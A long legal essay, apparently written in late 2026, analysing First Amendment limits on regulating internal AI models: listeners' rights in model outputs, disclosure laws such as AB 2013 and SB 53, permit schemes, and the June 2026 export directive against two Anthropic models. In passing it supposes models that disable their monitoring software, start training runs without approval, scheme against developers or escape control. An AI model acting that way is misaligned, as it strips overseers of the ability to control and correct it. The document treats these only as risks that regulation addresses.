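Imagine that a researcher asks an unreleased model why last week's training run failed. The model writes her a two-page memo explaining that the training data contained thousands of duplicate documents. It then writes a program to remove the duplicates, which another system runs without anyone reading it. The model generates 200,000 worked mathematics problems for its successor to train on, and finally sends a command that starts a new training run.

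No court appears to have ruled on outputs like these from an internal model, so the assessments below are inferences from decisions on other subjects.

| Output | Speaker | Listener | Idea conveyed | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo | Unclear; the researcher, if she adopts it as her own | The researcher | Why the training run failed | Fairly strong, as a listener's claim |
| Program executed unread | Unclear | None; a computer executes it | A method that a programmer could understand, but nobody reads it | Weak |
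| Training data | Perhaps the developer, if it selected the material | None at first; users of the next model may be affected later | Mathematical reasoning, received only by a model | Weak, unless the rule targets an opinion |
| Command | None | None; software receives it | Nothing beyond the instruction to start | Very weak |

The researcher has a good claim, as a listener, to the memo because she asked a specific question and can identify the information she would lose. A court would still have to accept that readers have rights in text that no person wrote, but the same is true of a claim about a public chatbot. Her claim is only slightly weaker if nobody outside the company can read the memo.

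Her claim would also depend on whether the rule kept the memo from her. A ban on letting models explain training methods would do so, but a requirement that the company store a copy would not. If she rewrote the memo in her own words and sent it to her manager, she would become a speaker herself, and *Givhan* would help her much more.

The program to remove duplicates might look just like the source code that courts protected in the encryption cases, but Bernstein and Junger wanted other people to read their code. A court following the Third Circuit's decision on gun files would ask who or what receives the program, and here only a computer receives it. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech even though it instructs a computer, because of what it can convey to people. If an engineer later sent the program to a colleague to explain the method, that exchange could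 be speech, but it would not make the earlier run speech.

The mathematics problems are the hardest case of the four. If the developer chose the topics and discarded bad examples, it has some basis for comparing itself to an editor. It could also cite Kennedy's sentence about creating information. But the drug records in *Sorrell* became reports that people read, whereas the developer uses the problems to adjust the next model's weights.

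If a state required companies to check a sample of machine-written training data for errors before using it, the state would be regulating how a company makes a model, much as a food safety rule regulates how a company makes soup. If the state instead banned training data that criticised the governor, it would be trying to control what people read from the next model. Kennedy's comparison with ink would then fit well, even if nobody read the training data. If the next model also stayed inside the company, the people affected would be the company's staff, who have rights as readers too.

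The command to start the training run might be a single line that names a file and a number of chips. It conveys information to the software only in the sense that a light switch conveys information to a bulb. The company could still argue that the training run is scientific research, but that separate claim would not make the command speech.

### Outputs that someone might read later

A company could object that people may eventually read all four outputs, since its computers probably store them. An engineer may open the program if it fails, a safety team may look through some of the mathematics problems, and an investigator may study the log of commands after an accident. *Stanley* gives this objection some support, since the First Amendment protected Stanley's films while they lay unwatched in a drawer, and a book is likewise speech before anyone opens it.

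The usual reply is that if the possibility of a reader made a signal speech, every machine signal would count. A thermostat signals a boiler to switch on, and signals from a car's sensors determine how much fuel its engine uses. Engineers can record these signals and read them later. If that made them speech, a carmaker could challenge limits on exhaust fumes by arguing that they restricted the signals its software sent to its engines. Any company could also get free speech protection for an automated process by paying someone to skim the logs.

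This is a good reason to reject the objection as a general rule, but some machine signals inform people, such as the seismograph readings that Rozenshtein thought might deserve protection. If a state barred scientists from reading or publishing that data, the restriction on exchanging information would be hard to defend under *Sorrell*. So it would be a mistake to conclude that the First Amendment never protects access to what a machine produces.

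Courts could avoid both extremes by asking what the rule prevents. If a state forbids a company to run a program until someone has tested it, engineers can still read the program, copy it and argue about it. If the state orders the company to delete the program so that nobody can learn from it, engineers can no longer read it. The company can therefore have a strong free speech claim against the deletion order and a weak one against the testing rule, even though both apply to the same file.

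This approach also explains why a film kept at home differs from a logged command to start a training run. A film has little use except to be watched, and Georgia punished Stanley because it objected to what he might see. The command sets thousands of chips to work whether or not anyone reads it, so a state that requires approval for it is concerned with what the chips do.

Such a rule would give the command a reader, because an employee would have to look at it before approving it. It would be strange if this made the command speech and the rule a restriction on speech, since the rule gives the employee information she might not otherwise have received. If she approved every command without reading it, *Vartuli* would count against the company.

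Harder cases will arise when people and models use the same channel. Suppose several models discuss an experiment in plain English while two researchers read along and sometimes reply. A rule that shut down the whole discussion would also interrupt the researchers, who could object on their own behalf. The discussion could continue under a rule that only stopped the models from launching experiments without permission.

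Defense Distributed's failed complaint suggests that a developer relying on human readers would also need evidence of who reads the outputs, what those readers learn and how the rule hinders them. That would be easy to provide for the researcher's memo but hard for commands that staff open only when something breaks.

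## Duties to report on internal models

A company can object to a duty to report on an internal model even if the model's weights and outputs are not speech, because the report is in the company's own words. The Ninth Circuit has held that forcing a company to disclose information triggers First Amendment review.

Courts often apply only light First Amendment review to reporting duties. Companies file tax returns, accident reports and notices of chemical spills, and they rarely challenge these requirements in court. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a Ninth Circuit decision about drug prices, Judge Lucy Koh calls reports of this kind "a common feature of modern government". A court might view a duty to report on an internal model the same way, or it might view it as an order to take a position in a public argument. Much depends on whether the company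 must supply facts or opinions, and on who will read them.

### How factual disclosures became harder to defend

For years after *Zauderer*, the 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisement, courts usually applied its lenient test when a state made a business disclose facts. Sokhansanj and Arnold say this changed with *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was about the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

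The Court added that it was not questioning ordinary safety warnings or factual disclosures about products. Even so, the decision gave companies grounds to argue that a required disclosure is not "uncontroversial", and the Ninth Circuit has accepted that argument beyond politics. It has ruled against cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms when starchy food is fried, and for glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the danger. Experts disagree at least as much about whether an AI model might escape its developer's control. If a state made a company declare that its internal model posed such a risk, the company could cite these cases.

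In 2024 the Ninth Circuit decided two cases on a different ground, holding that the required reports were not commercial speech. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that made large social media companies tell the state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The trial judge had let the law stand under *Zauderer*. The appeals court applied strict scrutiny because the companies had to restate their practices in the state's terms and so reveal their views on controversial subjects. It accepted that a company's existing terms of service and moderation policies might be commercial speech, but objected to making the company give opinions about those policies and reasons for them.

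*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required online businesses to report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material, and on how they would reduce that risk. The reports were for the state, not the public, and California argued that the First Amendment did not apply to them. The court disagreed. It said the law "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State" and again applied strict scrutiny.

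*NetChoice* is an awkward precedent for states that regulate frontier AI, because a summary of catastrophic risk from an internal model is also a confidential report in which a business predicts harm. But the harm in *NetChoice* came from what children might read, so each business had to judge other people's speech on the state's behalf. Sokhansanj and Arnold think this raised a concern about censorship even apart from politics. A developer that reports whether a model can switch off its monitoring software is not judging anyone's speech. A later court could limit *NetChoice* to reports that require such judgments, although the *NetChoice* court also objected more generally to making businesses give subjective opinions.

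### xAI's challenge to the training data law

xAI's suit against California's AB 2013 is the first to test these cases on an AI law. The law covers generative AI systems that are publicly available to Californians, so it does not cover a purely internal model. A developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training data that addresses twelve topics, including who owns the data, whether the developer bought or licensed it, whether it contains personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic (machine-generated) data. If a company trained its public chatbot on text from an internal model, it would have to disclose that it had used synthetic data, but the law does not expressly require it to describe the internal model.

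Transformer reports that xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company asked for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending enforcement while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused the request on 4 March 2026.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces Bernal's reasoning at length. The Ninth Circuit had already treated compelled statements as commercial speech when they informed people about an "actual or potential" transaction. Bernal thought the summaries required by AB 2013 did this, even though they do not advertise anything. For example, someone with a medical question might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it.

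xAI replied that California really wanted to expose bias in training data and so influence what its models say. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this. The remark about bias that xAI quoted came from a trade union federation that had backed the bill.

Bernal then had to choose between two tests for commercial speech, *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson*. He said he might be inclined to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial, as *Zauderer* requires. But the Supreme Court had rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, and a training data summary was further from that setting than the cases the Court had considered. He therefore applied *Central Hudson*, under which he could ask whether California had demanded more than it needed.

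Bernal did not fully answer that question. He doubted that the summaries would be useless to every customer, but said later evidence might show that they were of limited use or that the law went too far. xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but an injunction required a likelihood. xAI fell short partly because its case lacked specifics. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". A developer with specific evidence about its own data might do better.

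xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. A brief on California's side from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit, sets out and answers the company's main points. xAI says that commercial speech covers only speech proposing a transaction, that it has no economic motive to publish these facts, and that AB 2013 resembles the law in *X Corp.* The brief answers that food makers have no economic motive to mention saturated fat either. It compares the summaries to a list of ingredients, and adds that xAI's own lawyer had compared training data to ingredients when arguing that the data was a trade secret.

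California's brief calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" because they help consumers choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute's brief relies less on consumer choice, arguing that transparency laws help people make decisions "as both consumers and citizens", according to the institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The argument about citizens would also apply to an internal model, but courts have built the commercial speech doctrine around consumers.

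On 18 November 2026 xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's ruling. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The appeal concerns only a preliminary injunction, so the judges could affirm the ruling without saying much about which legal test is right. A supporter of the law told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low".

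### A report about a model with no customers

If California extended AB 2013 to internal models and required the same summary for each, Bernal's argument would not apply, because these models have no customers. A court might then apply strict scrutiny instead of the *Central Hudson* test used for the original law, even though the summaries would contain similar facts in similar language.

*Stolfi* raises the same difficulty. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to explain certain price increases of ten per cent or more to a state agency, which publishes most of what it receives. Koh classed these reports as commercial speech because they contained economic information about drugs on sale. She noted that figures such as a drug's distribution costs make little sense apart from sales of the drug. The number of training runs that an internal model has started by itself is different, because people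 would want to know it for reasons unrelated to buying the model.

If the company intends to release the model in six months, a state could instead point to transactions with future customers, since the Ninth Circuit's phrase includes potential transactions. This argument would not help with a model that the company never intends to sell. It would also make the strength of a disclosure law depend on the company's release plans, which the company can change at any time.

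A better argument for disclosure is that customers buy products that internal models helped make. Someone choosing a chatbot for a hospital might want to know that an unreleased model wrote most of the chatbot's training code and that no engineer checked the code. A federal appeals court has upheld labels telling shoppers which country their meat came from, and those labels also describe a product's history. But this argument justifies only disclosures that bear on the finished product. It doesn't justify making a company report whether its internal model might attack a power company, because customers have no more interest in that risk than anyone else.

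Investors are also buyers, and a state might justify a reporting duty by saying that it informs them. A decision of 9 November 2026 on California's climate laws suggests that this will not always be enough. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had sued to stop two of these laws. One of them, SB 261, requires companies with revenue above $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. The Ninth Circuit held that SB 261 probably violates the First Amendment, even though investors are an obvious audience for such reports.

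The other law, SB 253, requires companies with revenue above $1 billion to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court declined to block the duty to disclose emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys. But it held that a duty to disclose indirect emissions, from suppliers and others the company does not control, was probably unconstitutional.

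At the January hearing, the judges had tested the distinction between standardised factual data and a narrative that requires judgement, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026). The outcome fits that distinction fairly well. A company can measure the fuel it burns, but it has to estimate much of what its suppliers emit and predict how a warmer climate will affect its profits.

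The decision gives some reason to think that a state can demand facts about how a company operates its internal models without pointing to a buyer, since a factory's emissions are also a fact about operations and not a feature of a product for sale. But the decision counts against a law that requires a company to publish its own assessment of catastrophic risk. Such an assessment looks much like an SB 261 report, in which a company also predicts future harm and describes what it is doing about it.

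That law could survive strict scrutiny. Preventing an incident that kills more than 50 people is about as compelling an interest as a state can have, and much more urgent than informing investors. But the state would have to explain why the company must publish its assessment, since the agency responsible for emergencies could act on a confidential copy. California, New York and Illinois have all chosen confidential filing for their internal-use summaries, and a company would cite those laws as proof that a less restrictive rule was available.

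### Reports that only the state reads

Case law gives more support to requiring confidential filings than to requiring publication. Koh distinguishes laws that make a company address the public or its customers from laws that make it report to an agency, and cites several decisions in which courts saw little constitutional problem with requiring reports to an agency.

In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), the Eighth Circuit rejected a compelled speech challenge to a tax form on which people who receive cash payments must identify who paid them. The court reasoned that the taxpayer only had to give the government information his clients had given him, not spread a message he disagreed with.

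The disclosure at issue in *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011) is closer to a report on an internal model because it involved business strategy. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires large investment managers to list their holdings every quarter and publishes the lists unless it grants an exemption. A manager seeking an exemption might have to describe its strategy to the agency and explain why publication would hurt it. Full Value objected to giving even the agency this information. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the duty to report to the agency under a test close to rational-basis review. It did not decide the challenge to publication because it found that challenge premature.

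In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina requirement that professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they collected went to charity. The Court said the state could instead publish the financial forms that fundraisers had to file with it. Both methods would make the facts public, but the Court objected to making fundraisers recite them while asking for money.

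Koh would prefer a rule, drawn from these decisions, that a duty to report to the government faces strict scrutiny if it requires a political or ideological statement, and otherwise usually does not. The drug manufacturers wanted strict scrutiny to be the starting point for every such duty unless the report was commercial speech. Koh points out that their rule would endanger Form 990, on which American charities report their missions and finances to the tax authorities, because a charity's description of its mission is not commercial speech.

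An internal model's developer is in the same position as the charity, so the choice between these rules could decide its case. The lack of customers would hardly matter under Koh's rule, but under the manufacturers' rule it would expose even a table of figures to strict scrutiny. The *Stolfi* panel did not choose between the rules. It found the drug reports commercial and upheld the law under *Central Hudson*, so Koh's preference may persuade later judges but does not bind them. Judge Carlos Bea, dissenting in part, thought the duty to explain price increases compelled non-commercial speech and failed strict scrutiny.

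*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) is the main obstacle to treating confidential filings as routine. California required charities to give the state the names of their major donors and promised to keep the names private. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement. The state had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms on its website and had hardly ever used such forms to start an investigation.

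In *NetChoice*, the Ninth Circuit relied on *Americans for Prosperity* to hold that a report to the government is not exempt from the First Amendment. But the constitutional interest in the earlier case was narrower than that suggests. Donors feared harassment if their names came out, and the Court was protecting their freedom to associate with a cause. Koh finds no sign that the justices considered the form listing the donors to be compelled speech subject to strict scrutiny. The decision could therefore help a developer much more if a state demanded the names of employees who had opposed a training run than if it demanded a count of the runs.

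The case is also a practical warning for agencies that collect summaries about internal models. If an agency never read the summaries, a company could argue that the state did not need them. A leak would make people doubt the agency's next promise of confidentiality.

A company might care more about secrecy than about speech. xAI separately argues that AB 2013 would destroy the value of its trade secrets, and a developer that had never released a model would have more secrets left to protect. Koh found no authority for considering confidentiality in the free speech analysis, so the trade secret argument is mainly about property. Oregon's experience suggests that companies will often claim trade secrets. By May 2020, drug manufacturers had claimed 4,865 of them in 1,112 reports. The state had published none of that material when the Ninth Circuit ruled five years later.

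The Supreme Court may settle some of this. In their petition, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*, the manufacturers ask whether a government reporting requirement gets only intermediate scrutiny, and passes it, so long as it aims to correct "information asymmetries" about particular products. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026) lists the petition as pending. *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 the justices asked the federal government for its opinion of the case, which they do for about a dozen petitions a term. Since Oregon publishes most of what it collects, even a clear win for the manufacturers might leave some doubt about reports that stay confidential.

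### Three ways to draft one duty

A state worried about internal models that start training runs by themselves could write a reporting duty in any of the ways below. No court has ruled on such a duty, so the last column is inference.

| Draft | What the company must do each quarter | Closest decision | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential facts | Tell a state agency how many training runs an internal model started without human approval | *Full Value Advisors* | Good |
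| Confidential risk judgement | Tell the agency how likely the model is to start a run against the company's wishes, and whether the safeguards are adequate | *NetChoice*, unless a court limits it to judgements about speech | Uncertain, probably better than even |
| Published risk judgement | Post that same assessment on the company's website | The ruling on SB 261 | Poor |

The count of training runs is the easiest to defend because the company can take it from its own logs and need not say whether the number is alarming. But the count is factual only if the terms that define it are. An engineer might approve a hundred runs with one click, or approve a plan and leave the model to choose the runs. If the statute said that such runs lacked "meaningful" approval, the company would have to apply the state's judgement to its own conduct. Asking how many runs a named employee had approved individually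 would be safer.

A state can also ask for reasons without asking for opinions. Bea worried that Oregon would make drug companies recount their internal debates about pricing. The state's lawyer told the court that a manufacturer could satisfy the law by listing "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return". A developer could similarly list what it had considered before letting a model start training runs, such as the cost of staff time or the results of a particular test. The list would describe the past without committing the company to any view about the dangers of AI.

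The confidential risk judgement is a harder case because it requires the company to give an opinion. A company that thinks fears about loss of control are exaggerated would argue that the state was forcing it to take part in a public controversy on the state's terms. The state would answer that the company could report a risk of almost zero, and that a prediction about software is no more ideological than an engineer's opinion of a bridge. It could also cite Koh's reading of *NetChoice* and *X Corp.*, under which both decisions depended on the opinions being political or ideological. The state's argument seems stronger, but a judge who read the language of *NetChoice* literally could easily rule for the company.

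California's SB 53 is somewhat safer from a free speech challenge than the draft in the table. It requires companies to summarize any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use, so they mostly report existing conclusions in their own words. That makes the duty more like a requirement to disclose existing policies, which the court in *X Corp.* was willing to treat more leniently. Companies must still use some of the state's terms, because the statute defines catastrophic risk and requires them to publish a framework that addresses it. New York and Illinois take much the same approach.

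The frameworks are more open to a free speech challenge than the summaries because companies must publish them. Most of a framework describes what the company does, which is closer to a policy than to a prediction. Where a framework covers models on sale, the state can argue that it informs customers. The passages on internal use have the weakest connection to any customer, and a company would have the most reason to complain there that the state had chosen the topic.

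Starting in 2028, Illinois will require companies to publish audit reports, which raises a different problem. A company will have to circulate someone else's opinion, which may be unflattering, rather than give its own. The natural comparison is with companies that publish an auditor's opinion of their accounts. But investors use those opinions to decide whether to buy shares, and an audit of how a company manages a model it does not sell is less closely connected to any purchase.

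*Riley* suggests a way for a state to inform the public about internal risks. The agency could collect the facts in confidence and publish its own account, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed. The company would still have to file a report, but any alarming statements to the public would be the government's. This approach would not make an otherwise unconstitutional filing duty lawful, and it would require officials who understood the reports well enough to summarise them.

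No developer appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law by early December 2026. Even xAI, which is challenging AB 2013 in court, has published a frontier AI framework, dated the day after it filed that suit. If a developer does sue, a court could rule on each duty in a statute separately. The climate decision distinguished a company's own emissions from its suppliers' emissions within a single law, and a court could likewise block a requirement to publish risk assessments while leaving the confidential reporting requirements in force.

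## Approvals, access orders and injunctions

A company that must report to the state can keep using its model while it prepares the report, but an approval requirement makes it wait, and a court order can make it stop. California, New York and Illinois do not require official approval for internal use. In June 2026, however, the federal government ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to two of its models. That autumn, Florida and a group of nonprofits asked state courts to restrict or halt the development of new models.

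### When a permit is a prior restraint

Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors before showing it. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without doing so, and the state convicted him, although it conceded that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It did not forbid film licensing altogether, but it required these safeguards:

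- the censor must bear the burden of going to court and proving that the Constitution does not protect the film;
- the censor must either approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed period;
- the court must decide promptly.

Maryland's law left it to the exhibitor to sue and set no deadline. In the only reported case, a final ruling in the film's favor took six months.

Other decisions concern the standards officials apply. Birmingham, Alabama, let its commissioners refuse a parade permit if they thought the public welfare or morals required it, and the city used the law against civil rights marchers. In *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court said a law requiring a permit for speech needs "narrow, objective, and definite standards". Without them, an official can refuse a permit because of the applicant's message and give another reason.

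The Court has required fewer procedural safeguards when officials are not judging what someone wants to say. *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990) concerned licences for sexually oriented businesses. The lead opinion still required a prompt decision and prompt court review, but did not make the city go to court to defend each refusal. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a content-neutral permit rule for large events in parks did not need the *Freedman* procedures. Mark and Scher take this to mean that a content-neutral scheme needs no procedural safeguards, which goes slightly too far because the Court still required adequate standards and a way for judges to review the decision.

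Many permits have too little to do with expression for any of these rules to apply. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), a mayor had almost complete discretion over permits for newspaper racks on public pavements. The Court let a newspaper challenge the law without first applying for a permit. It contrasted rack permits with building permits, which officials can rarely use for censorship, though it acknowledged that an official might try if an unpopular newspaper wanted to build a new plant.

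### A permit to use a model internally

A state might require a company to get a permit before using its most capable models internally. If running a model is conduct, this permit would be much like the building permit a newspaper needs for a new plant. The company could not challenge the permit law merely because officials might abuse it. It would have to wait for a refusal and show that officials had refused because of its views.

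Mark and Scher analyse a broader scheme that they call "approval regulation", modelled on the agencies that certify aircraft, approve drugs and license nuclear reactors. The scheme would cover training, the release of weights and customers' access to a model, but they do not discuss internal use separately. They call a licensing scheme for speech an "administrative" prior restraint, which can be lawful if it has the right safeguards. They call an outright ban on publishing something a "classic" prior restraint, which is almost never lawful. They say that to justify a classic restraint, the government must show that the speech will cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a phrase from Justice Potter Stewart's concurrence in the Pentagon Papers case.

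Mark and Scher expect approval regulation to survive even if the First Amendment protects AI development. They argue that safety tests are meant to contain conduct, such as a model seeking power or scheming against its developer, not to censor ideas. They admit this distinction is hard to make because language models mostly produce text. A test of whether a model will write instructions for a biological weapon depends on the content of that text, so a court might apply strict scrutiny.

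Mark and Scher think such a test could pass even then. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court upheld the ban on material support for terrorist groups without making the government prove that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. They think judges would accept this reasoning more readily for biological weapons than for a model escaping human control, which some judges might find too abstract.

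A permit for internal use could avoid much of this difficulty. An internal model's answers are read by the company's own staff, so a state would usually worry less about what they might learn than about what the model might do. The state could test whether the model disables monitoring software or starts training runs without permission, but not what it will write. That would make the permit content-neutral, but the state would have to justify it by the danger of the model's actions, which Mark and Scher expect judges to find more speculative.

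The safeguards that Vagle recommends for licensing weights are sensible precautions, but courts designed them for films and parades, and they would be hard to apply to internal models. An agency might need weeks to test a model, much longer than the two hours a censor needed to watch a film, and engineers may retrain the model in the meantime. If every change required a new permit, even a short deadline for each decision would cause repeated delays.

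The burden of proof is another problem, because an agency cannot easily prove that a model is dangerous when the company has nearly all the evidence. A state could require the company to submit its test results and then make the agency use them to justify any refusal. *FW/PBS* gives this compromise some support, though the Dallas businesses in that case did not need to supply technical evidence that their premises were safe.

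### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary government review of frontier models for up to 30 days. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as a way for government and industry to collaborate on deploying these models. Later that month, one developer showed the government what its next models could do and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of trusted partners.

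A company ordinarily cannot challenge a review as a prior restraint if it is free to decline the review. But in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court looked at how a supposedly voluntary scheme worked in practice. A Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the books. The commission had no power to ban anything, but the Court treated its notices as an unlawful system of prior restraint.

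A developer might compare the federal review to that scheme, especially if officials hinted that a company could lose its export rights by declining the review. The developer would still have to show that the government was restraining speech. That would be harder for a company pressed to delay an internal training run than it was for a book distributor.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had drawn up a framework under the order but had not published it. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and finds it unclear which models it covers and who has access to the framework. A company without access could not tell whether the framework covered a model it used only internally. If courts did treat model use as speech, an unpublished standard would be very hard to reconcile with *Shuttlesworth*, because neither applicants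 nor the public could check whether officials were following it.

### The export directive of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives its arrival time as 5:21 p.m. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers.

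The government and the company disagreed about the danger. Anthropic said the letter gave no details and officials seemed worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them too.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the administration's account, as given by its former AI adviser David Sacks. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that people could use the weakness to operate a cyberweapon, and that the administration imposed the control after Anthropic refused its request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

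The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for exports that would not otherwise require one. The department can send such letters without warning or public comment, and has used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Just Security, the method is familiar but the breadth of this order is unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one of the regulations cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter, however, applied to foreigners from every country.

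### Foreign employees and deemed exports

The directive covered Anthropic's own staff, as the company's statement expressly says. Mayer Brown reports that the licence requirement applied to foreign nationals whom Anthropic employed in the United States. Permanent residents did not count as foreign nationals. For foreign employees without permanent residence, the order therefore restricted internal use. An engineer on a temporary work visa could lose access to a model that an American colleague was free to use, even if neither sent anything outside the building.

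Export law can apply inside a single office under the "deemed export" rule. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing controlled source code to a German engineer in San Francisco can therefore count as exporting it to Germany.

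The rule fits some internal uses better than others. Rozenshtein considers a model's weights the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. A control on weights would hardly affect ordinary customers, who never receive them, but it would affect foreign employees who work with them. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might also shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

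The Harvard essay argues that a company has not "released" its technology to a customer who only types questions into the model, because the customer sees an answer but not the weights, architecture or source code. The same reasoning would apply to an employee who uses the model this way, such as a foreign lawyer at Anthropic who used Fable to edit a contract. The Commerce Department had long treated remote use of software in much the same way. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

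The government could reply that access to a model may eventually reveal much of what its weights contain, because someone who asks it enough questions can train another model on its answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay responds that the deemed export rule excludes object code, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it.

Export law also has an exception for software that a company has already distributed widely. According to the Harvard essay, Anthropic could plausibly have relied on it. The exception does not cover a model that a company has never released.

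A foreign employee might bring a First Amendment claim as a reader of the model's answers. The Supreme Court has long held that foreign nationals living in the United States have freedom of speech, so a foreign engineer in San Francisco could make this argument. A foreign colleague in London probably could not, because the Court said in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign citizens abroad have no rights under the Constitution. The engineer would still have to persuade a judge that the First Amendment protects reading a model's output. It would be harder for her to challenge a rule that only kept her from copying the weights.

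The June letter restricted access of every kind, which would help her. If a court accepted her claim, it could compare the licence requirement with *Freedman*:

| Safeguard | The June directive | A possible permit for internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | None, according to Rozenshtein, who calls the letter "standardless" | Published tests of what the model does |
| Short deadline | Export rules generally allow 90 days, or longer if the President takes up the application | A fixed period suited to testing a model |
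| Court review | Limited, because Congress exempted export decisions from the usual statute for challenging agencies | An appeal that a court must hear quickly |
| Burden of proof | On the company, which must apply for a licence | On the agency, once the company has submitted its test results |

*Bernstein*, the encryption case, involved the same body of export regulations. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit panel held that the regulations were an unlawful prior restraint on source code, because officials had no clear criteria, the President could hold an application indefinitely and courts could not review a refusal. The opinion is no longer binding, but its criticisms apply quite closely to the June directive. Its premise may not apply, since the judges were protecting code that a mathematician wanted to publish.

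### The Legion suit and the end of the restrictions

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive. The company makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It said losing Fable had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

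MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued the government had exceeded its powers under the export control and emergency powers statutes. The emergency powers statute does not let the President restrict trade in "informational materials", and Legion said this exemption covered the model. An argument like this could let a judge protect access to information without first deciding whether AI output is speech. But the Commerce Department had relied on the export control statute, which has no such exemption.

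On 26 June the department sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. This removed the restriction on internal use of that model after two weeks. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not address exemptions for Fable 5, so Anthropic's foreign staff apparently still needed a licence to use it.

Anthropic later restored international access to its models, and Legion dropped its suit. Spencer Fane represented Legion, and its *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* says the case had raised broader questions about government authority. The court never answered them, so the department could try the same method again. If a company lost an internal model for two weeks, the order might end before any judge could review it. *Freedman* requires prompt review to prevent this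 kind of delay, but only for restraints on speech.

### Anthropic's retaliation claim

Anthropic's suit over its designation as a supply chain risk is based on the company's own public criticism of the Pentagon, so the claim does not depend on whether its models produce anything resembling speech.

*Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) shows how this kind of claim works. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a county in Kansas and often criticised its commissioners, who ended his contract. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects government contractors from retaliation for their speech. Umbehr's claim was based on his criticism, so the Court did not have to decide whether hauling rubbish was expressive. He still had to show that the criticism was a substantial reason for the decision, and the county could win by proving that it would have ended the contract anyway.

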